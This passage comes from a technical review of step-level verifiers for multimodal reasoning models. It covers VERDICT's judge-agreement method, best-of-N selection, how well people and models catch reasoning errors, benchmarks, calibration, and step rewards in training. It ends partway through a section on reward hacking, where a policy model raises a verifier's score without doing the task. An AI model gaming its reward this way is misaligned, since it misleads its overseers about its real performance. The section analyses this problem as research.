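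Requiring two rejected steps before failing a chain cuts false alarms to 2.3% with a single check, but it also lets most errors through. If the verifier catches 80% of wrong steps, a 12-step chain with one wrong step fails 84% of the time under the one-rejection rule but only 16% under the two-rejection rule. It is better to have a single rejection trigger a second look, for example by a different model or with a closer crop of the image, and to fail the step only if the second look also rejects it.

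### Why a risk flag should stop the chain

Averaging is least suitable for judging risk. If nine harmless steps each have a safety score of 1 and the instruction to mix the bottles has a score of 0, the chain averages 0.9. Adding ten more harmless steps raises the average to 0.95, although the instruction is just as dangerous. AURA is vulnerable to this problem because it picks the chain with the best average safety score.

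Accurate steps sometimes make up for a false one, as when the model rereads the label and corrects itself. But a correct description of the left-hand bottle doesn't reduce the danger of mixing it with the right-hand one. The risk check should therefore block any step it flags from reaching the user, however good the other scores are.

Most risk flags will be wrong when unsafe chains are rare, as the earlier calculation showed, so the threshold for a veto should depend on what stopping costs. Let *p* be the probability that a step is harmful, *h* the cost of letting a harmful step through, and *c* the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping is worthwhile when

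*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*)

If harm is 99 times as bad as a needless rewrite, the program should order a rewrite whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. If ending the conversation needlessly is ten times as bad as a needless rewrite, the threshold for ending it is about 9%. A builder can therefore use a low threshold for pausing and rewriting, and a higher one for refusing to answer. This works only if the risk score is a reasonably accurate probability.

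### Using disagreement between judges

Averaging across checks can also hide a problem. A step with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 has the same mean as one with three scores of 0.7, but in the first case one check has found something wrong. *VERDICT* uses disagreement between checks to decide whether to accept a step.

Its policy model proposes three versions of the next step. For each version, three judges return a score between 0 and 1:

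- The visual judge scores whether the image supports the step.
- The logical judge scores whether the step follows from the earlier ones and makes progress.
- The contextual judge scores whether the step stays on the question.

A formula then moves the three scores toward each other. Let *r*ᵢ be a judge's original score, *s*ᵢ its adjusted score, and *m*ᵢ the mean of the other two adjusted scores. The adjusted score is the value that maximises

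−(*s*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)² − λᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²

The first term penalises distance from the other judges, and the second penalises distance from the judge's own original score. The weight λᵢ, which the paper calls stubbornness, is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge. Setting the slope of the expression to zero gives

*s*ᵢ = (*m*ᵢ + λᵢ*r*ᵢ) ÷ (1 + λᵢ)

There is one such equation per judge, and together they have exactly one solution. If *S* is the sum of the three adjusted scores and *w*ᵢ = 1 ÷ (3 + 2λᵢ), then

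*S* = 2Σ(λᵢ*w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ) ÷ (1 − Σ*w*ᵢ)

*s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*S* + 2λᵢ*r*ᵢ)

For original scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, *S* is 2.12, and the adjusted scores are about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. The system accepts a step if the mean of its adjusted scores is above 0.6 and their dispersion (their average distance from that mean) is below 0.1. Here the mean is 0.71 but the dispersion is 0.11, so the system rejects the step. A step with three scores of 0.7 has no dispersion and passes.

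If several versions pass, the system keeps the one with the highest mean. If none passes, which happens at about 15% of steps, it keeps the one with the highest mean minus dispersion. The chain therefore always continues, even when every version is bad.

### What the adjustment really does

The main text of *VERDICT* states that the adjustment leaves the plain mean unchanged for any choice of λ. That is wrong, as the paper's own supplement shows. Adding the three equations together gives

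Σλᵢ*s*ᵢ = Σλᵢ*r*ᵢ

so the adjustment preserves the mean weighted by λ. It preserves the plain mean in general only if all the λ values are equal. Solving the equations with the published values shows that the plain mean of the adjusted scores is about 0.40 times the visual score, plus 0.32 times the logical score, plus 0.28 times the contextual score. The result therefore depends on which judge objects:

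| Judge that gives 0.3 while the others give 0.9 | Original mean | Adjusted mean | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Logical | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Contextual | 0.70 | 0.73 | Just over 0.10 |

The supplement reports that the mean moved by less than 0.01 in every benchmark case, but a lone objection from the visual judge can move it by 0.04. The shift can change a decision. For example, scores of 0.32, 0.77 and 0.77 have low enough dispersion to pass, but their original mean of 0.62 is above the threshold and their adjusted mean of 0.59 is below it.

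The paper credits the improvement over plain averaging to the way the method treats disagreement, but some of it could come simply from giving the visual judge more weight on tests that are mostly about seeing. The published baselines don't include a fixed 40/32/28 weighting, which would separate the two explanations.

Suppose step 2 of the bottle chain gets 0.2 from the visual judge, 0.8 from the logical judge and 0.9 from the contextual judge. Plain averaging gives 0.63, so the false claim about ammonia passes. VERDICT gives an adjusted mean of 0.59 and a dispersion of 0.13, so the step fails both tests. But if the visual judge misses the error, step 4 will probably pass too, because the judges assume that the earlier steps are correct and none of them checks for harm.

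### How much it helps

Qwen2.5-VL-7B served as both the policy model and all three judges. These are its average accuracies on six visual benchmarks:

| How the system chose each step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One version, no checking | 66.31% |
| Random choice from three versions | 66.87% |
| Highest score from any judge | 67.78% |
| Highest plain mean of the three judges | 68.70% |
| Adjusted scores and both tests | 70.15% |

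Plain averaging accounts for 2.4 points of the 3.8-point gain, and the adjustment and tests add the remaining 1.4. The full method takes 3.8 times as long as writing one chain. Writing three versions of each step takes most of that time. The nine scoring calls are short and add only 0.8 times the time needed for one chain. Running the work in parallel on three processors would cut the total to an estimated 1.6 times the single-chain time.

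High dispersion is only a weak sign that a chain will reach a wrong answer. On two of the benchmarks, when one candidate step was picked at random from a chain that ended wrong and another from a chain that ended right, the step from the wrong chain had higher dispersion about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On one of these benchmarks, 73% of the rejected steps belonged to chains that reached the right answer. When a step is rejected, the system should therefore try again rather than refuse to answer.

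The thresholds also don't suit every task. On 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning, accuracy was 59.0% with the standard confidence threshold of 0.6 and 68.7% with a threshold of 0.0001, which accepts almost any mean. On the other five benchmarks, 0.6 was the best of the settings tried. The paper takes the 3DSRBench result as evidence that the decision depends mostly on the dispersion test.

The size of that jump is hard to explain. The system always picks the accepted version with the highest mean, so lowering the threshold can change its choice only at steps where no version passed before. By the supplement's estimate, such steps occur in the hardest 10% to 20% of questions, and the system already got 48% of those questions right on 3DSRBench. Even if it got all the others right too, accuracy would rise by 5 to 10 points, and the reported rise is 9.7. The experiment should be repeated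 before anyone relies on the result.

A more basic weakness is that the method can't detect an error that all the judges share. If they all give a false step 0.9, dispersion is zero and the step passes. This may happen often when one model plays every role, because the visual judge is likely to misread the same labels as the policy model. The paper doesn't measure how often it happens. Replacing the judges with a 2-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on 3DSRBench to 0.4 points below the result with no checking, or 1.7 points below it when the scores were simply averaged.

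*A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) appears to be an earlier version of the same work. It has the same lead authors, formula and thresholds, and identical results on two benchmarks, so it isn't independent support. Comparing the two papers shows how much the gain from checking depends on the baseline. On CV-Bench-2D, a test of counting and spatial relations, accuracy without checking was 49.3% in the earlier paper and 74.3% in the later one, and the reported gain fell from 22.2 points to 5.0.

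### Choosing the best of eight answers

Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a verifier. Wang and colleagues tested it with six policy models on seven benchmarks, using eight answers per question:

| Policy model | One answer | Best of eight, chosen by VisualPRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 29.5% | 37.5% | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4% | 45.1% | +3.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8% | 41.2% | +8.4 |
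| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9% | 45.8% | +8.9 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4% | 50.7% | +6.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0% | 51.9% | +5.9 |

Much of this gain comes from having eight answers. With InternVL2.5-8B, VisualPRM beat majority voting by 2.4 points, so voting alone would have given about 6 of the 8.4 points. An outcome reward model trained on nearly the same data came within 1.5 points of VisualPRM. With 128 answers, VisualPRM beat majority voting by 3.1 points and the outcome model by 4.3. The outcome model's accuracy fell between 64 and 128 answers, possibly because a larger pool contains more bad answers that it can mistake for good ones.

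A verifier is useful here only if it gives different answers different scores. When InternVL2.5-78B judged the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions, accuracy reached only 34.2% because the judge gave most of them similar scores.

Wang, Guan and colleagues ran a similar test with EVPV-PRM, their trained verifier combined with EVPV's gate. Their published overall figures don't equal the average of the six benchmarks they list, and VisualPRM's include a seventh, DynaMath. Averaging the six benchmarks that both papers list gives a fairer comparison:

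| Policy model | One answer | VisualPRM | EVPV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.7% | 45.1% | 46.4% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 41.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.5% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

EVPV-PRM did worse than VisualPRM on two benchmarks with the smaller policy models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 22.1% on MathVision against VisualPRM's 25.7%, and 29.5% on the vision-only part of MathVerse against 35.8%. It trailed by 1.5 and 6.6 points with the 26-billion-parameter model, but led on both benchmarks with the largest model.

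Gaps in the checklists might partly explain why EVPV-PRM trailed. In the audit, policy models' checklists failed to mark 10.6% of the steps that needed the image on MathVision, compared with 5.9% overall. But the rate was only 4.4% on MathVerse, where EVPV-PRM trailed most.

The comparison is also not controlled. The VisualPRM results match those in the VisualPRM paper, so the two verifiers probably chose from different sets of answers. EVPV prompts the policy model to write the checklist and to take a different approach in each of the eight attempts. Either instruction could change the quality of the answers before verification. A fair test would have both verifiers rank the same eight answers.

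Voting and scoring can also be combined. Suppose five answers call the two bottles safe to mix, with an average score of 0.4, and three call them dangerous, with an average of 0.8. A majority vote picks "safe". Adding up the scores for each conclusion gives 2.0 for "safe" and 2.4 for "dangerous", so "dangerous" wins despite having fewer votes.

### What to do with a rejected step

Selecting among finished answers is one of four possible responses to a bad score:

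| Response | When it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Select another answer | The policy model is right some of the time | None of the answers is right |
| Resample the step | The error was a chance slip | Every new version repeats the error |
| Correct the step | The verifier can explain what is wrong | A mistaken verifier spoils a sound chain |
| Ask a person | The checks disagree or the stakes are high | The reviewer misses the error too |

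Selection is the easiest method to build because the verifier doesn't affect how the policy model generates answers. But it can only return an answer that the policy model produced. If the policy model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, eight independent attempts will all be wrong 66% of the time.

Resampling, which VERDICT uses, catches a mistake before later steps build on it. It works better for arithmetic slips than for blurred print on a label, which the model may misread the same way every time. Correction is more promising for such misreadings because the verifier can pass on new information, as SAFE does with its diagnosis and guidance. But the verifier needs to be right, because the policy model may adopt a false correction as readily as a true one.

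A sensible order for the bottle chain would be to correct step 2 if the label contradicts it, then resample step 3 if it still doesn't follow. If the policy model produces step 4 anyway, the risk check should block it. After two or three failed attempts, the program should either refuse to recommend mixing the products or send the case to a person.

### How well people catch bad reasoning

Human review is often the last safeguard, but people miss many errors in written reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 online workers and showed each one a picture with a short scenario, a model's moral judgment and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest contained an inserted error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). Participants reported whether they saw a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to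 7 how much they agreed with the judgment and how much they trusted the system.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inserted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants who missed an error rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, almost the same as people who read sound reasoning. Those who caught an error rated them at 3.30 and 1.99. The study shows that an unnoticed error does little to reduce trust. It can't show that agreeing with a judgment makes people less careful, because noticing an error could also lower their agreement.

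Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one 50.4% of the time when the reasoning was hedged and 40.5% of the time when it was confident. These figures appear to include explanations with no errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. The effect was strongest for missing steps.

Automated judges had the same weakness. Park and colleagues gave the task to six vision-language models, which caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of missing steps. People who review only what a model has flagged will therefore never see many of these gaps, and they would miss many even if they reviewed everything. In the bottle case, for example, the reasoning could leave out the ingredients of the glass cleaner.

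Better instructions helped the models. With a generic prompt, a judge model caught 31% of missing steps. A prompt that described the error types raised this to 79% and left the false-alarm rate on sound reasoning at 20%. A prompt aimed only at missing steps caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

Adding a second human reviewer involves a similar trade-off. If two reviewers judged independently at the rates in the table and either could reject a chain, they would catch 63% of missing steps, up from 39%, and reject 29% of sound chains, up from 15.5%. Real reviewers would probably overlook some of the same gaps, so the increase in missing steps caught would be smaller.

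The participants were online workers making quick judgments about moral questions, which often have debatable answers. A trained chemist checking advice about cleaning products would probably do better. Even so, a builder shouldn't just show a reviewer a polished chain and ask for approval. The reviewer could instead start with the photograph and the question, list the facts that the answer depends on, and then check whether the chain includes them. Park and colleagues didn't test this procedure, but it would give the reviewer a specific way to notice that the ammonia is missing.

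## Measuring how reliable a verifier is

To learn how often a verifier is wrong, researchers have to run it on steps whose correctness is already known and count its mistakes. The usual test for multimodal verifiers is VisualProcessBench, which Wang and colleagues built alongside VisualPRM.

### What a VisualProcessBench score means

VisualProcessBench contains 2,866 solutions to questions with images, mostly in mathematics, divided into 26,950 steps. Annotators saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the solution, and marked each step correct, incorrect or neutral. The verifier has to find every incorrect step, not just the first.

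The researchers divided the solutions into ten batches, reviewed about 10% of each, and sent a batch back if they found mistakes. A review of that size catches careless work but can miss scattered errors. If 2% of the solutions in a batch of 300 had a wrong label, checking 30 of them would find a mistake less than half the time.

Excluding the neutral steps leaves 16,585 correct and 7,691 incorrect steps. A verifier that called every step correct would be right 68% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 40.6, the average of an F1 of 81.2 on correct steps and 0 on incorrect ones. Tossing a coin for each step would give F1 scores of 57.7 and 38.8, for a macro-F1 of 48.3. Wang and colleagues give 50.0 for random guessing, which is the highest score a guesser can expect and requires guessing "correct" 68% of the time.

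Several published scores are close to these floors. InternVL2.5-8B scored 48.0, with an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones. We can calculate from those two F1 scores that it flagged roughly 14% of the incorrect steps and 13% of the correct ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a step was correct.

The newest result comes from *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026), which introduces BayesianPRM, a verifier with 8 billion parameters that combines 20 estimates of each step's score.

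| Verifier | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 40.6 | Calculated |
| InternVL2.5-8B, prompted | 48.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| Coin toss | 48.3 | Calculated |
| InternVL2.5-78B, prompted | 52.6 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 60.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| VisualPRM | 62.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| BayesianPRM | 62.2 | Qiao and colleagues |
| Athena | 65.9 | Wang, Liu and colleagues |
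| RelPRM | 66.2 | Gui and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 67.1 | Wang, Guan and colleagues |
| EVPV-PRM | 67.5 | Wang, Guan and colleagues |
| VRPRM | 69.2 | Chen and colleagues |

The prompted models in this table all date from 2025 or earlier, and models released in 2026 would probably do better.

The same model can score differently in different papers, as VisualPRM did in Kuang and colleagues' test. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.9 in Wang and colleagues' test and 53.6 in Wang, Guan and colleagues', and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 60.5 and 57.2 on the same two tests. Papers may also calculate the overall score differently. Qiao and colleagues call theirs "micro-F1" over all steps, which for two classes normally equals accuracy. On that measure, always answering "correct" would score 68, higher than any verifier they tested. But their overall scores are close to the average of their macro-F1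 scores on the five question sources, so they probably used something closer to macro-F1.

Macro-F1 also combines two error rates that matter separately. These three invented verifiers would get nearly the same score on VisualProcessBench:

| Incorrect steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Macro-F1 | Clean ten-step chains with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 67.9 | 3% |
| 50% | 15% | 68.2 | 20% |
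| 35% | 3% | 67.4 | 74% |

The last column assumes that mistakes are independent. If a flag stops the chain, only the third verifier is remotely usable. The first might be good enough for choosing among eight answers, where a false alarm does less harm. A builder who sees only a published score of 67.5 can't tell which of these verifiers the score describes.

### Finding every error and nothing else

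*Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* (Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter test called PRMBench-V. GPT-4o wrote solutions to science and mathematics questions with images. The researchers removed the last step of each solution, gave the rest to three models, and kept the solution only if all three reached the right answer. GPT-4o then inserted nine types of error into the solutions to 907 questions, one type at a time, and adjusted the later steps to fit. After human annotators checked the results, the test had 8,163 faulty solutions.

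A verifier gets credit for a chain only if it flags every incorrect step and no others. Suppose the labels mark steps 2, 3 and 4 of the bottle chain incorrect, and a verifier flags steps 2 and 3 but passes step 4, the instruction to mix the products. It scores zero under this rule, though it would get full marks on a test of finding the first error. Its precision (the share of its flags that are right) would be 100%, and its recall (the share of incorrect steps it flags) would be 67%.

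The best of 16 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 0.34. The table gives its scores alongside the highest score by any model and those of MM-PRM, a trained process reward model:

| Inserted error | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best score | MM-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a subject's rules | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Circular reasoning | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Contradiction | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Misread image | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
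| Unsupported certainty | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| False statement made to look right | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Redundant step | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| False fact | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Missing premise | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| All types | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The leading models in this test date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The strict rule makes moderate error rates look severe. A verifier that judged 90% of steps correctly, and made its mistakes independently, would judge every step of a ten-step chain correctly only 35% of the time.

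The two trained verifiers, MM-PRM and URSA-RM-8B, scored 0.14 and 0.16 overall, well below the large general-purpose models but above four of the small ones. Because these verifiers give scores instead of verdicts, Chan and colleagues counted their lowest-scoring steps as flagged and set the number of flags to the true number of errors, which gave them an advantage. In a seven-step chain with one error, picking a step at random would succeed 14% of the time. MM-PRM nevertheless had the highest score of any model on false facts and unsupported certainty. Its near-zero scores on redundancy and circularity fit Song and colleagues' finding that verifiers trained to separate right steps from wrong ones rarely detect a true statement that adds nothing.

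A benchmark score is useful to a builder only if it predicts how well the verifier will work. Chan and colleagues had seven of the general-purpose models choose the best of 16 answers to each question from MMK12, a set of school problems. The models' PRMBench-V scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the accuracy of their chosen answers, and the correlation was nearly the same for a second policy model.

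With only seven models, though, the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.98. MMK12 also supplied some of the benchmark's questions. In the selection task, the models scored whole answers, not individual steps, so the correlation may partly reflect that more capable models do better at both tasks. None of the seven models was a trained verifier.

### First errors, error types and images alone

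*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a verifier judges steps, picks the best of several solutions, and chooses the next step in an unfinished solution. Its 9,745 cases come from science, mathematics and everyday reasoning. Most of the models tested are from 2024 or early 2025, but the differences between tasks are still informative.

| Model | Finding the first error | Judging every step | Picking the best of five solutions |
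|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.1 | 50.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.8 | 51.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.8 | 65.2 | 81.6 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 55.3 | 28.2 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.8 | 74.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 51.2 | 74.4 | 85.3 |

InternVL2.5-38B was the best of the 12 models at finding the first error but far below chance at judging every step. Qwen2-VL-7B could barely tell right steps from wrong ones, yet it picked solutions as well as GPT-4o did. This may be because Xu and colleagues always included the dataset's original solution among the five candidates. Models wrote the other four, so a verifier might recognise the original by its style. A builder should therefore test a verifier on the task it will perform.

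The step-judging task is also easier than real use because the prompt includes the correct answer. Even with this help, GPT-4o's average score for judging steps was 63.1 in science but 46.3 in mathematics, and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 averaged 67.3 in science but 38.2 in mathematics.

In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. GPT-5 inserted exactly one error into each chain. Twenty experts then reduced 10,000 candidates to 3,148, and a further quality check left 1,997. Each tested model has to say whether the chain misreads the image, misuses outside knowledge, misunderstands the question or reasons badly, but it doesn't have to find the faulty step. In a second version of the test, the model can also answer that the chain contains no error.

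| | Naming the error type | With "no error" as an option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0% | 55.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.2% | 51.6% |
| Always "misuses outside knowledge" | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| Human experts | 76.2% to 89.5% | Not reported |

The paper's random baseline is 23.5%, but 880 of the 1,997 chains misuse knowledge, so a model that always chose that error type would score 44.1%. Three of the 12 models scored below 44.1%.

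Every model lost accuracy on MMErroR when "no error" became an option. But every reasoning chain in the benchmark contains an error, so it can't measure false alarms. A model that reported an error every time would lose nothing in the version with that option, while one that was cautious about reporting errors would score worse. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe that version as a stress test.

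The models also answered the original questions, and they did better on those where they had named the error correctly than on those where they had named it wrongly. A model that judges its own reasoning chains is therefore likely to miss errors on the questions it can't answer.

Another benchmark tests only the visual part of checking. For *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,594 true-or-false questions about whether an image matches a description, rule or piece of code. The correct answer is "true" for half of them, so a verifier that approves everything scores 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5% and GPT-5 scored 74.4%, compared with 93.2% for people.

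These averages combine tasks with very different results. Gemini scored 58.0% at judging whether a path through a maze was valid, while people scored 99.7%. But Gemini did better than people at comparing a typeset formula with its source code, scoring 79.9% to their 70.6%. Many of the questions are about model-generated images, so the benchmark is an indirect guide to how well a verifier checks claims about photographs.

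### Approval bias and position

Many verifiers approve steps too readily. Wang and colleagues read the judgments of open-weight models on VisualProcessBench and found that the models tended to write favourable analyses and call most steps correct. On PRMBench-V, precision was usually higher than recall, so the models missed many errors but were more often right when they flagged a step.

In *What, Whether and How?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in models judging a newer kind of reasoning, in which the policy model crops or enlarges parts of the image as it works. Their benchmark has 1,206 reasoning chains of this kind, with 12,714 steps, all labelled by people. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 78.9% of correct samples but only 38.8% of incorrect ones.

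These figures don't fit the paper's main results, where Gemini's overall accuracy is 36.8%. Because there are more correct steps than incorrect ones, its accuracy should be close to 60%. The two tables may cover different samples or use different scoring, so I would trust the direction of the bias more than its size.

The benchmark also shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models, 52.4%, but its F1 was 2.6 and it detected at most 4% of any type of error. It apparently judged nearly every step to be correct, which gives an accuracy close to 52.8%, the share of steps that are correct.

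Accuracy also varied with a step's position, sometimes dropping from high to near zero between consecutive steps. The chains alternate between cropping the image and writing text, and most models did better on the text steps, so the type of step probably explains part of this variation. In Xu and colleagues' tests, later errors made it harder to choose the next step but had little effect on judging steps in a finished solution.

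The position of steps can also inflate a verifier's score. On VisualProcessBench, most incorrect steps come in the middle of a solution, so a verifier could gain points by rating opening steps as more likely to be correct than later ones, regardless of their content. Evaluators can check for this by scoring a rule based only on step number on the same chains. If the verifier barely beats that rule, it may have learned little beyond step position.

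### When a score of 0.8 should mean 80%

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match how often steps are correct. Of the steps it scores around 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Any rule that compares a probability with how bad a mistake would be, such as the earlier rule for stopping a harmful step, depends on calibrated scores.

There are two common ways to measure calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. Expected calibration error groups steps with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share that were actually correct. Suppose a verifier scores 200 steps at 0.9, of which 150 are correct, and 100 steps at 0.3, of which 40 are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error, which is their average weighted by the number of steps, is about 0.13.

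Qiao and colleagues measured calibration against the share of 16 continuations from each step that reached the right answer, the same idea as a Monte Carlo label. They divide the error into two parts:

score − *q*₂ = (score − *q*₁) + (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

Here *q*₁ is the chance of success for the model that produced the training labels, and *q*₂ is that for the policy model in use. The first part is the verifier's error, and the second appears whenever the two models differ in ability. If the labelling model would succeed from a step 80% of the time and the policy model only 50%, a verifier that had learned its labels perfectly would still score the step 30 percentage points too high.

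In tests with the policy model held fixed, the verifier's errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem but were much larger for geometry problems from a source left out of training. With a weaker policy model, the verifier's scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems.

Some of the calibration was very poor. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the solutions, an ordinary process reward model had a Brier score of 0.254 on MathVision and 0.270 on the vision-only part of MathVerse. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 a verifier would get by giving every step 0.5.

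BayesianPRM reduces overestimation by giving more weight to the lower estimates among its 20, and to those that past data suggest are reliable for that step. With InternVL3-8B as the policy model, its average calibration error was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for the ordinary model. Accuracy when choosing the best of 16 answers improved less, from 55.0% to 56.5%, while majority voting got 54.3%. Better calibration may not change which answer ranks first, since lowering every answer's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

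A builder can also adjust a verifier's scores after training it. One method replaces each score with the success rate of past steps that had similar scores. Qiao and colleagues found this and two related corrections less effective than BayesianPRM. They fitted the corrections to held-out training data but tested them on other benchmarks, so the corrections may work better when fitted to data from the verifier's actual use.

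Even a perfectly calibrated score in these tests would give the chance of reaching the right answer, not the chance that the step is true. A builder needs human labels to learn how often steps scored 0.8 are true.

Chan and colleagues use labelled chains to turn a judge's ratings into probabilities. Suppose a judge gives four stars out of five to 60% of the chains that read the image correctly and to 30% of those that misread it. If 20% of chains misread the image, the chance that a four-star chain is free of misreadings is

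(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.89

If half of all chains misread the image, the chance falls to 0.67. A builder who takes the error rate from a benchmark full of inserted errors will therefore get the wrong probabilities for ordinary use. Chan and colleagues calculate such a probability for each error type and multiply them. Choosing answers by this product beat choosing them by the average of the judge's ratings by up to 4.8 points.

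### Testing a verifier before using it

None of these benchmarks can show how well a verifier will do on a builder's own questions, so the builder should test it on those questions. The test should use reasoning chains written by the policy model that the verifier will check, because results can vary greatly from one policy model to another. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), a two-stage system looks for the first mistake that an AI agent makes while operating a phone. Across the six agents tested, its precision was between 80% and 95%, but its recall ranged from 38% to 70%. The builder should repeat the test whenever the policy model changes.

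People should label the steps, preferably people who know the subject. At VisualProcessBench's rate of about five cents a step, labeling 5,000 steps would cost about $270, though experts such as chemists would charge more. Two people should independently label some of the same chains, since a verifier can't be expected to agree with the labels more often than people agree with each other. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) directs human effort by having two models from different companies label each step, then choosing what kind of human review each example gets based on whether the models agree. People should still check some of the cases where the models agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

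Each step needs separate labels for evidence, continuity and risk, so that the test shows which check should have caught an error. Existing safety tests may not supply these labels, because some of them, such as GuardTrace-VL's, label only whole cases.

The test also needs clean chains, meaning ones without errors, to measure false alarms. Their share of the test should be about the same as in actual use. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes pairing each clean chain with a copy that contains one inserted error but reaches the same correct answer. This is useful because a verifier can't tell the two apart by looking at the answer.

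Error rates measured on small samples are uncertain. If a verifier wrongly flags 15 of 300 clean chains, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. The builder should choose the threshold for flagging a step on one set of chains and measure the error rates on another, because error rates measured on the chains used to choose the threshold will look too low. The builder can also use the second set to test whether the scores are calibrated for each check.

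Finally, the builder should run the verifier again without the images, to see whether it was using them. Here is an invented result that should worry a builder:

| Check | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors caught without the image | False alarms without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual evidence | 62% | 6% | 59% | 7% |
| Continuity | 55% | 3% | 54% | 3% |
| Risk | 80% | 5% | 48% | 5% |

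Without the image, the continuity check should hardly change, the risk check should get worse if some dangers are visible only in the picture, and the visual check should fall to about chance. Here the visual check barely changes. It probably relies on how plausible a claim sounds, and "a glass cleaner without ammonia" sounds plausible.

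## Using step scores as a training reward

Developers can also use a verifier's scores to train the policy model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a program gives each response a reward, and an update makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average reward for the same question.

Suppose a model answers the question about the two bottles four times. Each response earns 1 point for a right answer and up to 0.5 for the share of its steps that the verifier accepts:

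| Response | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every step accepted | 1.50 | +0.69 |
| Right answer, half the steps accepted | 1.25 | +0.44 |
| Wrong answer, half the steps accepted | 0.25 | −0.56 |
| Wrong answer, half the steps accepted | 0.25 | −0.56 |

If one of the rejected steps in the second response is the false claim about ammonia, the update still makes that claim more likely, because the whole response scored above average. The step scores only weaken the push from +0.50, with an answer reward alone, to +0.44. Perceval, the verifier that quotes faulty phrases, corrects more precisely by lowering the credit for the flagged words.

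### Why a good ranker can be a bad teacher

A verifier's mistakes affect what the policy model writes next when its scores are used as a training reward, but not when it only picks the best of eight answers. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that the verifier overrates. In best-of-eight selection, about 0.8% of questions will have such a response among their eight. A training run with 8,000 responses will include about eight of them even if the trick stays equally rare, and each high reward makes it more common.

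This is reward hacking, which means raising the verifier's score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute it to the way a reward compresses many qualities into one number, so that a valid proof and an invented argument can get the same score. Training then pushes the model toward unusual responses, for which the verifier had few training examples and is least reliable.

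Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens with images. Their rewards score whole responses, but a step reward can go wrong in the same ways. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using three rewards:

- The first reward checks whether the model refused and compares that with a risk label.
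- The second adds credit for words that also appear in a reference answer.
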